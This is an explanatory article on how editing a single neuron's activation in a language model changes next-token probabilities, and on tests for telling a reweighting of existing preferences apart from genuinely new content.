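# Whether Changing a Single Neuron Shifts a Language Model's Token Preferences or Introduces New Content

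## Neurons, activations and next-token probabilities

In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, for an integer between 1 and 30, and it answered 17. When they raised one activation, a number inside the model, from -9.86 to -8.04, it answered 15.

The edit may simply have reweighted the options, shifting probability between replies that the model already found likely, with 15 already a close second. Or it may have introduced new content, meaning a reply that the prompt gave the model no reason to produce and that the model would practically never have given without the edit. To tell the two apart, one has to know what a neuron is and how its activation affects the probability of a word.

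### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single digits. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, about 50,000 in GPT-2 and about 150,000 in Qwen3. Qwen3-4B has no token for 17, so it writes 1 and then 7.

The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. One run of this computation is called a forward pass. To write a reply, the software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.

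A forward pass uses weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which stay the same for every prompt. Activations are intermediate results that the model computes anew for each token of each prompt. Every intervention discussed below changes activations but not weights, so the model returns to normal as soon as the intervention stops.

At each token position the model maintains a vector, a list of a thousand or more numbers, known as the residual stream. It starts out as a learned vector for the token at that position. It then passes through a stack of layers (36 of them in Qwen3-4B), each with an attention block and a feed-forward block, and both blocks add their output to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe the stream as a running sum:

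$$r_{\ell} = r_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{attention}_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}$$

Here $r_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the feed-forward block. Attention brings in information from the same position and earlier ones, while the feed-forward block works on each position separately. The first proposition of *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) is that the residual stream is the only channel between components in different layers or at different positions. A neuron can therefore affect the reply only by changing this vector.

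### What one neuron adds

For GPT-2, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the feed-forward block as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}}x + b_{\mathrm{in}}) + b_{\mathrm{out}}$$

where $x$ is the residual stream after a rescaling step. The matrix $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ turns $x$ into a longer list of numbers, the hidden layer. The function $\sigma$ then bends each of these numbers separately, and $W_{\mathrm{out}}$, the output projection, turns the list back into a vector that fits the residual stream. The $b$ terms are constants from training.

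A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer, and its activation $a$ is the value of that coordinate just before the output projection. GPT2-medium, a small model by present standards, has 98,304 neurons. Newer models such as Qwen3 and Llama 3 compute each hidden value as a product of two terms, so an activation of -9.86 is possible, whereas GPT-2's $\sigma$ never goes below about -0.17. Both designs work the same way after the hidden layer.

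Multiplying by $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ means taking each column of that matrix, multiplying it by the matching neuron's activation, and adding up the results. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, write the block's output as exactly this sum. So each neuron contributes

$$a\,v$$

to the residual stream, where $v$ is its column of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$. This column is the neuron's write direction. Training fixes $v$, and the prompt only determines $a$. If someone overwrites $a$ with another value $a'$, the residual stream at that position moves by $(a'-a)\,v$. In the opening example it moved by about $1.82\,v$. An edit to that neuron can push the stream further along $v$ or pull it back, and that is all it can do directly. The later layers then respond to the shifted stream, and they need not respond in proportion.

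Some earlier work defined neurons as the coordinates of the block's output, after the projection, instead of the hidden coordinates before it. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that accounts for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, and the sets they found among hidden coordinates were about 100 times smaller than those among output coordinates. They suggest this is because $\sigma$ acts on each hidden coordinate separately, which gives individual hidden coordinates a significance that output coordinates lack.

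### From the residual stream to probabilities

After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream at the final position, rescaling it to a standard size. This discards the vector's magnitude and keeps its direction (Liu, 2026, *Leverage Is Not Reach*). An edit therefore matters to the extent that it changes the stream's direction, and changes almost nothing if it only makes the stream longer.

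Next comes the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product of a token's row with the normalised stream is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With $z_i$ for the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) compresses all these steps into one expression, $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$, in which $h_L$ is the last residual stream, LN the normalisation and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. Two properties of the formula matter later on. The exponential is never zero, so every token in the vocabulary has some probability, however tiny. And the probabilities sum to one, so no token can gain unless others lose.

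To compare two tokens, researchers often use the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The denominator of the softmax cancels, which leaves the difference between the two logits:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = z_i - z_j$$

Log-odds are measured in nats. One nat corresponds to a factor of $e$, about 2.72, in the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, and zero means the tokens are equally likely. The same measure works for whole answers. Before the edit, Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 0.596 among the thirty permitted answers and 15 a probability of 0.404, so the log-odds of 17 against 15 were $\log(0.596/0.404)$, or +0.39 nat. After the edit, the probabilities were 0.492 for 17 and 0.507 for 15, and the log-odds were -0.03 nat. The edit therefore shifted the log-odds by -0.42 nat, which multiplied the odds of 17 against 15 by about 0.66. This modest shift changed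 the answer because the two probabilities were already close.

Logits are also the more practical scale. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), the effects of such edits are mostly additive in logits, while probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and understate them elsewhere.

### Ways of changing an activation

Researchers overwrite activations in several ways. The table lists each method's new activation value and the resulting shift in the residual stream at the edited position.

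| Intervention | New activation | Shift of the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | $0$ | $-a\,v$ |
| Setting to a mean | $\bar{a}$, the neuron's average over a set of prompts | $(\bar{a}-a)\,v$ |
| Patching | $a_s$, the neuron's value on another prompt | $(a_s-a)\,v$ |
| Adding | $a+\delta$ | $\delta\,v$ |
| Scaling | $\alpha a$ | $(\alpha-1)\,a\,v$ |

All of these shifts are along $v$ and differ only in size and sign. Liu therefore treats setting an activation and adding to it as a single operation, whose size is the dose. He makes an exception for models such as Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, which normalise the feed-forward block's output before adding it to the stream. This limits how far a neuron can shift the stream, whatever its activation.

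Zeroing a neuron is often not a neutral way to remove it, because many neurons don't rest at zero. The neuron in the opening example sits at -9.86, so zeroing it is a change of $9.86\,v$, over five times as large as the edit that turned 17 into 15 and in the same direction.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B two-choice questions about capital cities and measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the wrong one. Zeroing twelve selected neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons barely changed it. But the margin also barely changed when he replaced the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, or with their mean over those questions. The activations were nearly the same on every question, typically deviating from their average by 0.12, against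 a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing had therefore removed a constant that the model relied on, and the drop in margin was not evidence that the neurons carried information about particular cities such as Paris or Stockholm.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes how the effect of replacing an activation depends on the replacement value. Zero is an arbitrary choice that can take the model far from its normal range of activations. Using the mean over a set of prompts keeps whatever is constant across those prompts and removes what varies, so the result depends on which prompts were chosen.

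Patching tests more specifically whether the value from one prompt pulls the reply towards that prompt's answer. In another of Yavuz's experiments, Qwen3-1.7B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When he copied in the activations of twelve neurons from a prompt asking for the film's main character, the answer changed to "Simba".

Scaling a neuron's activation changes the residual stream a lot where the neuron is strongly active and not at all where the activation is zero, whereas adding a fixed amount changes it equally everywhere. Arora and colleagues scaled one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by factors from 0 to 2 on questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. This could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions.

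### Where an edit acts, and for how long

Every neuron has a separate activation at every token position, so the experimenter also has to choose positions. Any intervention in the table can act at one, several, or all positions, though patching requires a matching position in the other prompt. Yavuz intervened only at the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the first token of its reply.

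The experimenter must also decide whether to keep the edit on while the model writes, so that it acts again at the position of each new token. Huang and Liu zeroed a neuron at every position throughout the reply in some runs, but to turn 17 into 15, they edited only the last position before the number and removed the edit before the model processed the first digit.

Attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, so an edit cannot affect earlier positions. It can affect later ones, even after the experimenter removes it, because the model stores vectors for each position in a key-value cache that attention uses when processing later tokens. The cache entries from layers above the edited neuron retain the change. An edit in the last layer does not change the cache, so it can affect later positions only through the token the model picks.

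The effect of a one-off edit can fade quickly. In an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B in *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), writing activations into the model once reproduced 92 to 109% of the difference that a record of past observations makes to the model's estimate. After sixteen new observations, at most 12% of that difference was left, compared with 42% when the record itself was in the prompt. These edits were larger than an edit to one neuron, so the figures don't apply directly to single-neuron edits, but the results make it risky to assume that an edit at one position works like an edit that stays on.

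A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to the residual stream to push the model's output towards some property, such as a tone or topic. It need not align with any one neuron's write direction, and adding it can have the same effect as changing many neurons' activations at once.

### Why researchers look at the first token

Most measurements of single-neuron edits start with the first-token distribution, which gives the probability of every possible first token of the reply. The model computes it in a single forward pass over the prompt. Running one pass without the edit and one with it gives two complete distributions with no sampling noise. These include tokens too improbable to appear in any reasonable number of sampled replies.

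Comparing the models at the first token also isolates the effect of the edit, because the unedited and edited models receive the same text. After that token, their texts may differ. If one model opens with "The" and the other with "I", the second word depends on the first as well as on the edit. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) reports that the first token persistently influences how long a model reasons. To test this, the experimenters replaced an opening such as "Okay" with one such as "First" and kept up to 200 of the following tokens fixed.

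A chat model may begin its reply with a phrase such as "Sure, here is a number", so the first token doesn't always reflect the choice of interest. To handle this, Huang and Liu kept the model's own preamble in some experiments and supplied the words "The number is" in others, and they note that a different prefix can change the result. The first token after the prefix can still be uninformative. Both 17 and 15 begin with a 1, and the most probable first digit was the same with and without the edit. The edit moved 5 ahead of 7 only in the distribution for the second digit, after the shared 1.

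## What would count as new content

Reweighting is hard to distinguish from new content because the softmax gives every token a nonzero probability even in the unedited model. An edit can therefore only raise or lower existing probabilities.

Suppose an edit changes the logit of each token $t$ from $z_t$ to $z_t + d_t$. The new probability is $e^{z_t+d_t}/\sum_j e^{z_j+d_j}$. Dividing top and bottom by the old denominator gives

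$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)\,e^{d_t}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j p(j)\,e^{d_j}$$

The edit multiplies each old probability by its own factor $e^{d_t}$, and $Z$ rescales the results to sum to one. Any edit fits this formula, even one that makes the model write a recipe instead of a weather report.

A token's probability rises only if $d_t$ is larger than $\log Z$, so a token can become more likely relative to another token even as its own probability falls. According to Huang and Liu, the edit that turned 17 into 15 made 17 less likely but raised its log-odds against 23 by 0.40 nat. This happened because the probability of 23, which started below one in five million, fell by a larger proportion.

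Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, use the same formula for a change made by training. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check. In their idealised case, $d$ is the same constant for every correct answer and zero for every incorrect one, so training raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor and keeps their proportions to each other. They point out that many correct answers have a positive probability but are too improbable to appear in any realistic number of samples. They therefore treat a question as within a model's reach only if the probability of a correct answer exceeds some threshold $\epsilon$.

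(Wang and colleagues use "reweighting" for training that keeps a model's internal geometry and changes how the model uses it. That is a claim about the model's internals, and it doesn't settle which replies were likely beforehand.)

A made-up example shows why a threshold is needed. A vocabulary has four tokens with baseline probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.0999 and 0.0001, and an intervention raises the logit of one token at a time.

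| Token | Baseline | Second token +2 nats | Fourth token +2 nats | Fourth token +8.7 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.375 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Third | 0.0999 | 0.03 | 0.0998 | 0.06 |
| Fourth | 0.0001 | 0.00003 | 0.0007 | 0.375 |

Raising the second token's logit by 2 nats makes it the clear favourite, but the same increase leaves the fourth token's probability below 0.001. To match the first token, the fourth needs an increase of $\log(0.60/0.0001)$, or about 8.7 nats, which is roughly twenty times the shift that turned 17 into 15.

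The same formula describes the first change and the last, though most people would call the first a reweighting and the last new content. The fourth token counts as new with a threshold of 0.001 but not with one of 0.00001. The mathematics doesn't determine the right threshold, so experimenters who claim new content have to state the one they used, preferably one they chose before seeing the results.

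### The rank of the promoted token

The easiest test is to check where the token promoted by the edit ranked in the unedited model's distribution. If it was already second or third, the edit probably only reordered the leading candidates.

The usual cut-offs come from research on alignment tuning, the training that turns a base model, which merely continues text, into a chat assistant. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama-2-chat write replies with greedy decoding. At each position they gave the base model the same preceding text and looked up the rank of the chat model's token in the base model's distribution. They sorted positions by this base rank:

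- **Unshifted:** the token ranks first in the base model too.
- **Marginal:** it ranks second or third.
- **Shifted:** it ranks fourth or lower.

Over 1,000 examples, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and the openings of safety disclaimers, while the words that conveyed the answer were mostly unshifted. The two models also differed less at later positions. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches style and that the knowledge comes from the base model.

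*The Imitation Game* (2026) still uses this classification, applying the same cut-offs to mathematics and reasoning problems. After fine-tuning on worked examples, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted. After GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the figures were 95.1% and 0.2%.

For a neuron edit, the edited model replaces the chat model and the unedited model replaces the base model. In the invented example, the second token is then marginal and the fourth is shifted, as they should be. But a token's rank is a poor guide to its probability. On the prompt where Qwen3-4B switched from 17 to 15, those two answers together had all but 0.00012 of the probability, so the third-ranked number had at most about one chance in 8,000. If an edit had promoted that number, it would have counted as marginal because of its rank, and Lin and colleagues describe marginal tokens as still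 likely to be sampled. The opposite error is possible at the start of a story, where fifty openings may all be plausible but the fiftieth still counts as shifted. It is safer to report the baseline probability along with the rank.

The test also covers only one position at a time, so it would have missed the switch from 17 to 15 if it had been applied only to the first digit.

### Whether the unedited model ever gives the reply

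A more direct test is to sample many replies from the unedited model and look for the content that appeared after the edit. This test covers the whole reply, and it can show that an apparently new ability was already present. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, Wu and colleagues found that a model trained with verifiable rewards solved 96% on a single attempt, against 12% for its base model, but both models solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts at each. On other tasks, differences remained at the sampling budgets used. One trained model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved at least once.

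Any particular long reply is improbable, even an ordinary one. If a reply has forty tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, its exact wording has a probability of about one in a trillion. So the test needs a category, such as "the reply mentions horses", and a rule for deciding which replies belong to it. Wu and colleagues do this by adding up the probability of every correct answer to a question, however the model words it.

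A failure to find the content sets only an upper limit on its probability. If $n$ independent samples contain no instance, the 95% upper bound is

$$u_n = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 8,192 samples this is about 0.00037, and for 1,000 samples it is about 0.003. The fourth token in the invented example has a probability of 0.0001, so 1,000 samples would miss it about nine times in ten. Showing that a reply is rarer than one in a million would take about three million samples without it.

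Sampling settings can make a reweighted token look like new content. Many experimenters discard the least probable tokens before sampling. In one experiment, Huang and Liu used a top-p of 0.8, which keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches 0.8, and a top-k of 20, which keeps at most twenty tokens. Under that top-p setting, the third token in the invented example can never appear, despite its baseline probability of almost 10%, because the first two tokens already total 0.9. Raising its logit by 2 nats increases its probability to 0.45, so it survives the cut-off. Once the discarded tokens' probability is redistributed, a count of replies would show the token going from never appearing to appearing in 55% of samples, although the edit was a fairly ordinary reweighting. For this test, the unedited model should be sampled without a cut-off.

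### Splitting the change between the first token and the rest

Neither ranks nor samples give the size of the change or show how much of it lies in the first token. For that, researchers can use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $P$ for the unedited model's distribution over whole answers and $P'$ for the edited model's, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P'\,\|\,P) = \sum_y P'(y)\,\log\frac{P'(y)}{P(y)}$$

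The KL divergence of the edited model from the original is the average, over answers from the edited model, of the log of the ratio between each answer's probability after the edit and its probability before. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

The probability of an answer is the probability of its first token $t$ times the probability of the rest $r$ given that token. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the divergence splits in two:

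$$\mathrm{KL}(P'\,\|\,P) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,p)}_{\text{first token}} + \underbrace{\sum_t p'(t)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P'(r\mid t)\,\|\,P(r\mid t)\big)}_{\text{what follows}}$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the two first-token distributions. This is the chain rule for KL divergence, which *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) credits to the textbook by Cover and Thomas. The same split works at every later token. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves that the divergence between a steered model and its unsteered reference over a whole reply is a sum with one term per token, averaged over texts that the steered model writes.

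Suppose a model answers the question "What would you like to drink?" with two words. The first is "hot" with probability 0.8 or "cold" with probability 0.2. After "hot" comes "tea" or "coffee", at 0.5 each, and after "cold" comes "water" at 0.9 or "milk" at 0.1. Three edits then give these divergences, in nats:

| Edit | First token | What follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hot" and "cold" become equally likely | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
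| After "hot", "tea" rises to 0.9 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Both changes together | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

The first edit changes how often the model takes each branch but nothing inside the branches. The second changes only what happens inside the branches, so measuring the first token would miss it. In the third row, the change from coffee to tea is as strong as before, but it contributes 0.18 instead of 0.29 because the edited model now says "hot" only half the time. The rule weights each branch by how often the edited model takes it, so a large change in a rarely taken branch adds little.

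In Huang and Liu's number experiments, the first-digit term accounted for 40.9% of the total across eighteen prompts.

However, the divergence can't serve as the threshold, because an edit that adds new content can have a smaller divergence than one that only shifts preferences. Raising the second token of the four-token example by 2 nats gives a divergence of 0.45 nat. An edit that makes the model produce, in 1% of its replies, something that previously had a probability of one in a billion adds new content by any sensible standard. Its divergence is only about 0.15 nat, because the other 99% of replies hardly change.

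### Giving the unedited model the opening words

If the term for what follows is zero, the edit directly changed only the choice of first token. A rough check, for openings of any length, is to give the unedited model the first few words of the edited reply and let it continue. If it continues in the same way, the edit only needed to change the opening.

Lin and colleagues observed that untuned base models often handle questions badly, for example by repeating them or adding more questions. But when the researchers supplied the polite opening that distinguished the chat model's answer, "Thank you for asking! The", the base model went on to give a fluent answer.

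The result depends heavily on how many words of the edited reply the experimenter supplies. If the supplied text is "Horses are", almost any model will continue writing about horses, so agreement between the edited and unedited models is very weak evidence. Cutting the reply just before the topic appears is more informative. The experimenter can then move the cut forward one token at a time to find where the unedited model starts to continue on the same topic. The test also needs several samples from each model, because two continuations from the same model can differ by chance.

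A change can pass this test without being a reweighting, because the unedited model might readily continue from an opening that it would produce only once in ten million replies. In that case the new content is all in the opening, and researchers should report the unedited model's probability of producing those first words.

### Removing the edit after the first token

Another option is to apply the edit only while the model computes the first token. If the unusual content then disappears, it depended on the edit staying active, and if it survives, the edit's early influence was enough to sustain it.

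This can give a different answer from supplying one opening word to the unedited model, although the two look almost the same. In the switch from 17 to 15, the edit was already off when the model processed the shared digit 1, yet the model still wrote 15. The unedited model, given the same text through that 1, writes 17. The difference comes from the key-value cache, which still reflects the edit.

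Changing a model's cached activations can strongly affect its reply. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a small experiment with a model that had taken on a persona. The experimenters altered only the cached activations from the model's own earlier turns, not the text of the conversation. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered model called itself a "language model" every time. The paper describes its results as preliminary, and the experiment changed far more than a single neuron.

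The experimenter therefore has to discard the cache and have the unedited model reread the text from the beginning to isolate the effect of the words, which is the opening-words test again. Comparing the results when the cache is kept and when it is discarded separates the effect of the emitted token from that of the cache.

An answer's persistence after the edit is removed is only weak evidence that the edit introduced new content. The answer 15 persisted, but its baseline probability was already 0.404, so it is a clear case of reweighting.

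### New to the reply, but not to the model

Even a reply that the unedited model would practically never give may draw on information the model already contains. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model holds an answer that it doesn't produce. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations for a question and a proposed answer to estimate whether the answer is correct. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the reference answer never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

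One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. "Volvo Buses", the reference answer, had a probability close to zero and never appeared in the samples, though plain "Volvo" did. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

If someone found a neuron edit that made Gemma answer "Volvo Buses", the reply would count as new content under the sampling test. That would not show that the edit had taught the model anything about buses. The probe learned from labelled answers to other questions, so its success shows that the activations contain enough information to pick out the right answer, but not that the model ordinarily has a way to use that information. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, but someone who counts only what a model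 can say as knowledge would describe the same case differently.

An experimenter who overwrites a single neuron's activation supplies one number, and everything else that shapes the reply comes from the prompt and from training. One number can select among things the weights already encode, but it can hardly contain the name of a bus manufacturer. Yavuz's switch from "Scar" to "Simba" used twelve numbers, taken from a prompt to which "Simba" was the natural reply.

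The text an edit brings out doesn't necessarily reflect knowledge stored in the model. An edit can make the model produce a falsehood it would never otherwise have produced or, if the edit is large enough, scrambled text. Scrambled text counts as new under any probability threshold, because the unedited model almost never produces it. Anyone testing for new content therefore also has to check that the reply is coherent.

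## How one neuron's activation reaches the first-token probabilities

Overwriting a neuron's activation $a$ with a new value $a'$ moves the residual stream by $(a'-a)\,v$, so the size of the change depends on the activation the prompt would have produced. If an experimenter sets a neuron to 5, the stream moves by $4v$ on a prompt where the activation would have been 1, and doesn't move where it would have been 5. Where it would have been 8, the stream moves by $-3v$, so an edit meant to raise the activation lowers it. The prompt makes little difference only when the new value is far outside the neuron's usual range. In some experiments in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) replaced an activation with its mean only if it was above the mean, so that every edit moved the stream in the same direction.

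The shift can then reach the logits directly or through later layers. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines these effects separately. The total effect of an edit is the change in the output when everything after the edited component can respond. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its value from the unedited run. The indirect effect is the change when the edited component keeps its original value and the others take the values they would have had after the edit. The direct and indirect effects may not add up exactly to the total because the model isn't linear.

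An edit at an earlier position in the prompt can affect the reply's first token only through attention, because nothing else in the model carries information from one position to another.

### The direct route

If nothing else responds, the stream at the last position still differs by $(a'-a)\,v$ when it reaches the final normalisation. Let $S$ be the number by which the normalisation divides the stream, and hold it fixed for now. The logit of token $t$ then changes by

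$$d_t = \frac{a'-a}{S}\; u_t \cdot v$$

where $u_t$ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. The products $u_t \cdot v$ depend only on the weights. Multiplying the write direction by the unembedding matrix gives one such number for every token in the vocabulary, and sorting them gives a fixed list of tokens that the neuron raises or lowers. The prompt and the experimenter determine only the multiplier in front. A negative multiplier turns the list upside down, and an amount that is the same for every token cancels in the softmax.

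In 2023, participants in a 48-hour hackathon on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, investigated how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an" when the choice depends on a word it hasn't written yet. When they gave GPT-2 Large a prompt that mentioned "apple" and ended in "picked", it assigned a probability of 64% to the token " an" (the space is part of the token). They then used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, to compare the logits of " an" and " a". The difference rose sharply after the feed-forward block of layer 31.

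To find out which part of the block was responsible, they changed "apple" to "lemon", which made the model prefer " a", and patched in activations from the apple prompt. With $\Delta$ for the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a", they measured how much of the original difference each patch recovered:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{lemon}}}{\Delta_{\text{apple}}-\Delta_{\text{lemon}}}$$

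Patching the whole feed-forward block of layer 31 recovered 49%, and patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50%. The rest of the block therefore contributed nothing, on balance, to this choice. The logit lens had suggested the block was responsible for nearly all of the difference. The team guessed that a later layer, still working from "lemon", pushed the model back towards " a".

The neuron's write direction has a larger product with " an" than with any other token, and its products with variants such as " An" and "an" are also notably large. The team ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often " an" was the top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. But these activations occurred naturally, and such activations tend to occur where the rest of the model may also favour " an", so the result doesn't show that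 setting the neuron to the same value would produce " an" after any prompt.

On the fruit prompt this looks like reweighting, since the neuron shifts the model's preference between two articles that both fit. This also affects which noun follows, because the word after " an" has to begin with a vowel sound. Other neurons promote less specific sets of tokens. For example, one that the team picked out for " though" also promotes " however".

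### Clamping "dog" and "California"

Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, looked for neurons tied to particular concepts among the 458,752 in Llama 3.1 8B. Each activation in this model is the product of a gate and a second term, the up-projection. Davies multiplied the up-projection weights by the unembedding matrix to find neurons that strongly favoured one token. These weights help determine what a neuron responds to but are not its write direction, so the method doesn't give the direct effect described above.

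One neuron in layer 26 matched "dog", "puppy" and words for dog in other languages, and one in the last layer matched "California", "Sacramento" and "LA". Clamping these neurons, which means holding their output at fixed values between -500 and 500, changed the probability of the next token. After "My favourite animal is", the probability of "dog" fell to zero at strongly negative values and rose above 0.9 at strongly positive ones. After "I live in", the probability of "California" approached 1 at strongly negative values instead.

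The reversed sign is not so odd, because the weights he decoded don't show the direction of a neuron's effect. He also appears to have clamped only the up-projection term. If so, the gate still varied with the prompt, and the neuron's activation was the clamped value multiplied by the gate, so a setting of 500 can't be used directly as $a'$ in the formula.

The curve for "California" was much steeper than the one for "dog" and looked like a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Davies thinks this is because the neuron is in the last layer, and the formula for $d_t$ supports that explanation. No later layer processes the neuron's output, so as long as $S$ changes little, the log-odds of "California" against any other token change linearly with the activation. Converting linear log-odds to probability gives a sigmoid.

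Davies also asked the chat version of the model, "What is your favourite animal?" Without the edit, it talked about elephants, cats, sloths and occasionally dogs. One of his five sample replies describes a golden retriever. With the dog neuron clamped at 145, it always talked about dogs. Since the unedited model sometimes gives the same answer, this counts as reweighting under the sampling test. The question was already about animals, so the result doesn't show whether the neuron would bring dogs into a reply about something else. One of the edited replies praises "houndshounds" as a breed, which may mean the clamping was already distorting the text.

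Davies searched for a "Dumbledore" neuron but found one for "wizard" instead. When he clamped that neuron and asked the model for its favourite character, it talked about wizards but not Dumbledore. He did find a neuron for Sherlock Holmes, and clamping it reliably made the model mention Holmes.

### Promoting and suppressing groups of tokens

Gurnee and colleagues computed the list of direct effects for every neuron in five copies of GPT2-medium, trained from different random starting points. They describe three common patterns:

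- **Prediction neurons** raise a small, coherent group of tokens and leave most others alone. One raises the integers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.
- **Suppression neurons** lower such a group. One lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- **Partition neurons** raise one part of the vocabulary and lower the rest, for example by separating tokens that begin with a space from those that don't.

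Suppose a prediction neuron raises the logit of every year by 2 nats. The odds of 1969 against 1970 stay the same, but the odds of each year against any unaffected token rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. The neuron makes the model more likely to output a year, while the rest of the model determines which year is most likely.

Prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the model, and suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. They think these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but not certain. If a new word appears after someone zeroes a neuron that was suppressing it, the edit may only have made an existing candidate more likely.

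### Changing the shape of the distribution

Entropy neurons, which Gurnee and colleagues named, mainly change how spread out the probability distribution is, without favouring any particular group of tokens. Entropy, the measure of this spread, is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it.

Entropy neurons have unusually long write directions, yet they directly change every token's logit by almost the same amount. Stolfo and colleagues traced this to the unembedding matrix, which in GPT-2 Small turns a stream of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. About a dozen directions in the stream have almost no effect on the matrix's output, and entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions.

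Their effect comes from the final normalisation. A push in an ignored direction makes the stream larger without adding anything that the unembedding reads. The normalisation then divides the whole stream by a larger number, so the part that the unembedding does read becomes smaller. (Lengthening the stream along its own direction wouldn't do this, because the normalisation would undo the change.) If the divisor rises from $S$ to $S'$, all the logits shrink by the factor $\beta = S/S'$, apart from constant terms, and

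$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)^{\beta}}{\sum_j p(j)^{\beta}}$$

This has the same effect as raising the sampling temperature, so it can't change the tokens' ranking. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, doubling the divisor changes the odds from 4:1 to 2:1, and the probabilities become 0.67 and 0.33.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set six entropy neurons and 100 random ones to their mean activations. They measured the change in loss (how badly the model predicts the actual next token) over 25,600 tokens, once with the normalisation's divisor free to change and once with it frozen. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for the random neurons, but it removed much of the effect for the entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it.

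The strongest of the six neurons normally lowers the model's confidence. When the researchers gave GPT-2 Small a passage of 100 tokens twice in a row, the model predicted the second copy with high confidence. Capping this neuron's activation at its average on the first copy reduced the entropy on the second by up to 70%. The researchers also found that the neuron's activation depends partly on attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) that continue repeated text. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) cites this as a reason to investigate whether entropy neurons regulate copying from the context.

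Similar neurons exist in models from several families, including LLaMA2 7B. But the account is incomplete, because Gurnee and colleagues saw cases in which raising an entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy.

Stolfo and colleagues also discovered token-frequency neurons, which change each logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is in the training text. If $f(t)$ is that frequency and $c$ is the strength of the push, an idealised neuron of this kind gives

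$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)\,f(t)^{c}}{\sum_j p(j)\,f(j)^{c}}$$

A positive $c$ favours common tokens and a negative $c$ favours rare ones. Neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M has a negative $c$, yet raising its activation brings the model's output closer to the overall token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so suppressing them brings its output closer to the true frequencies.

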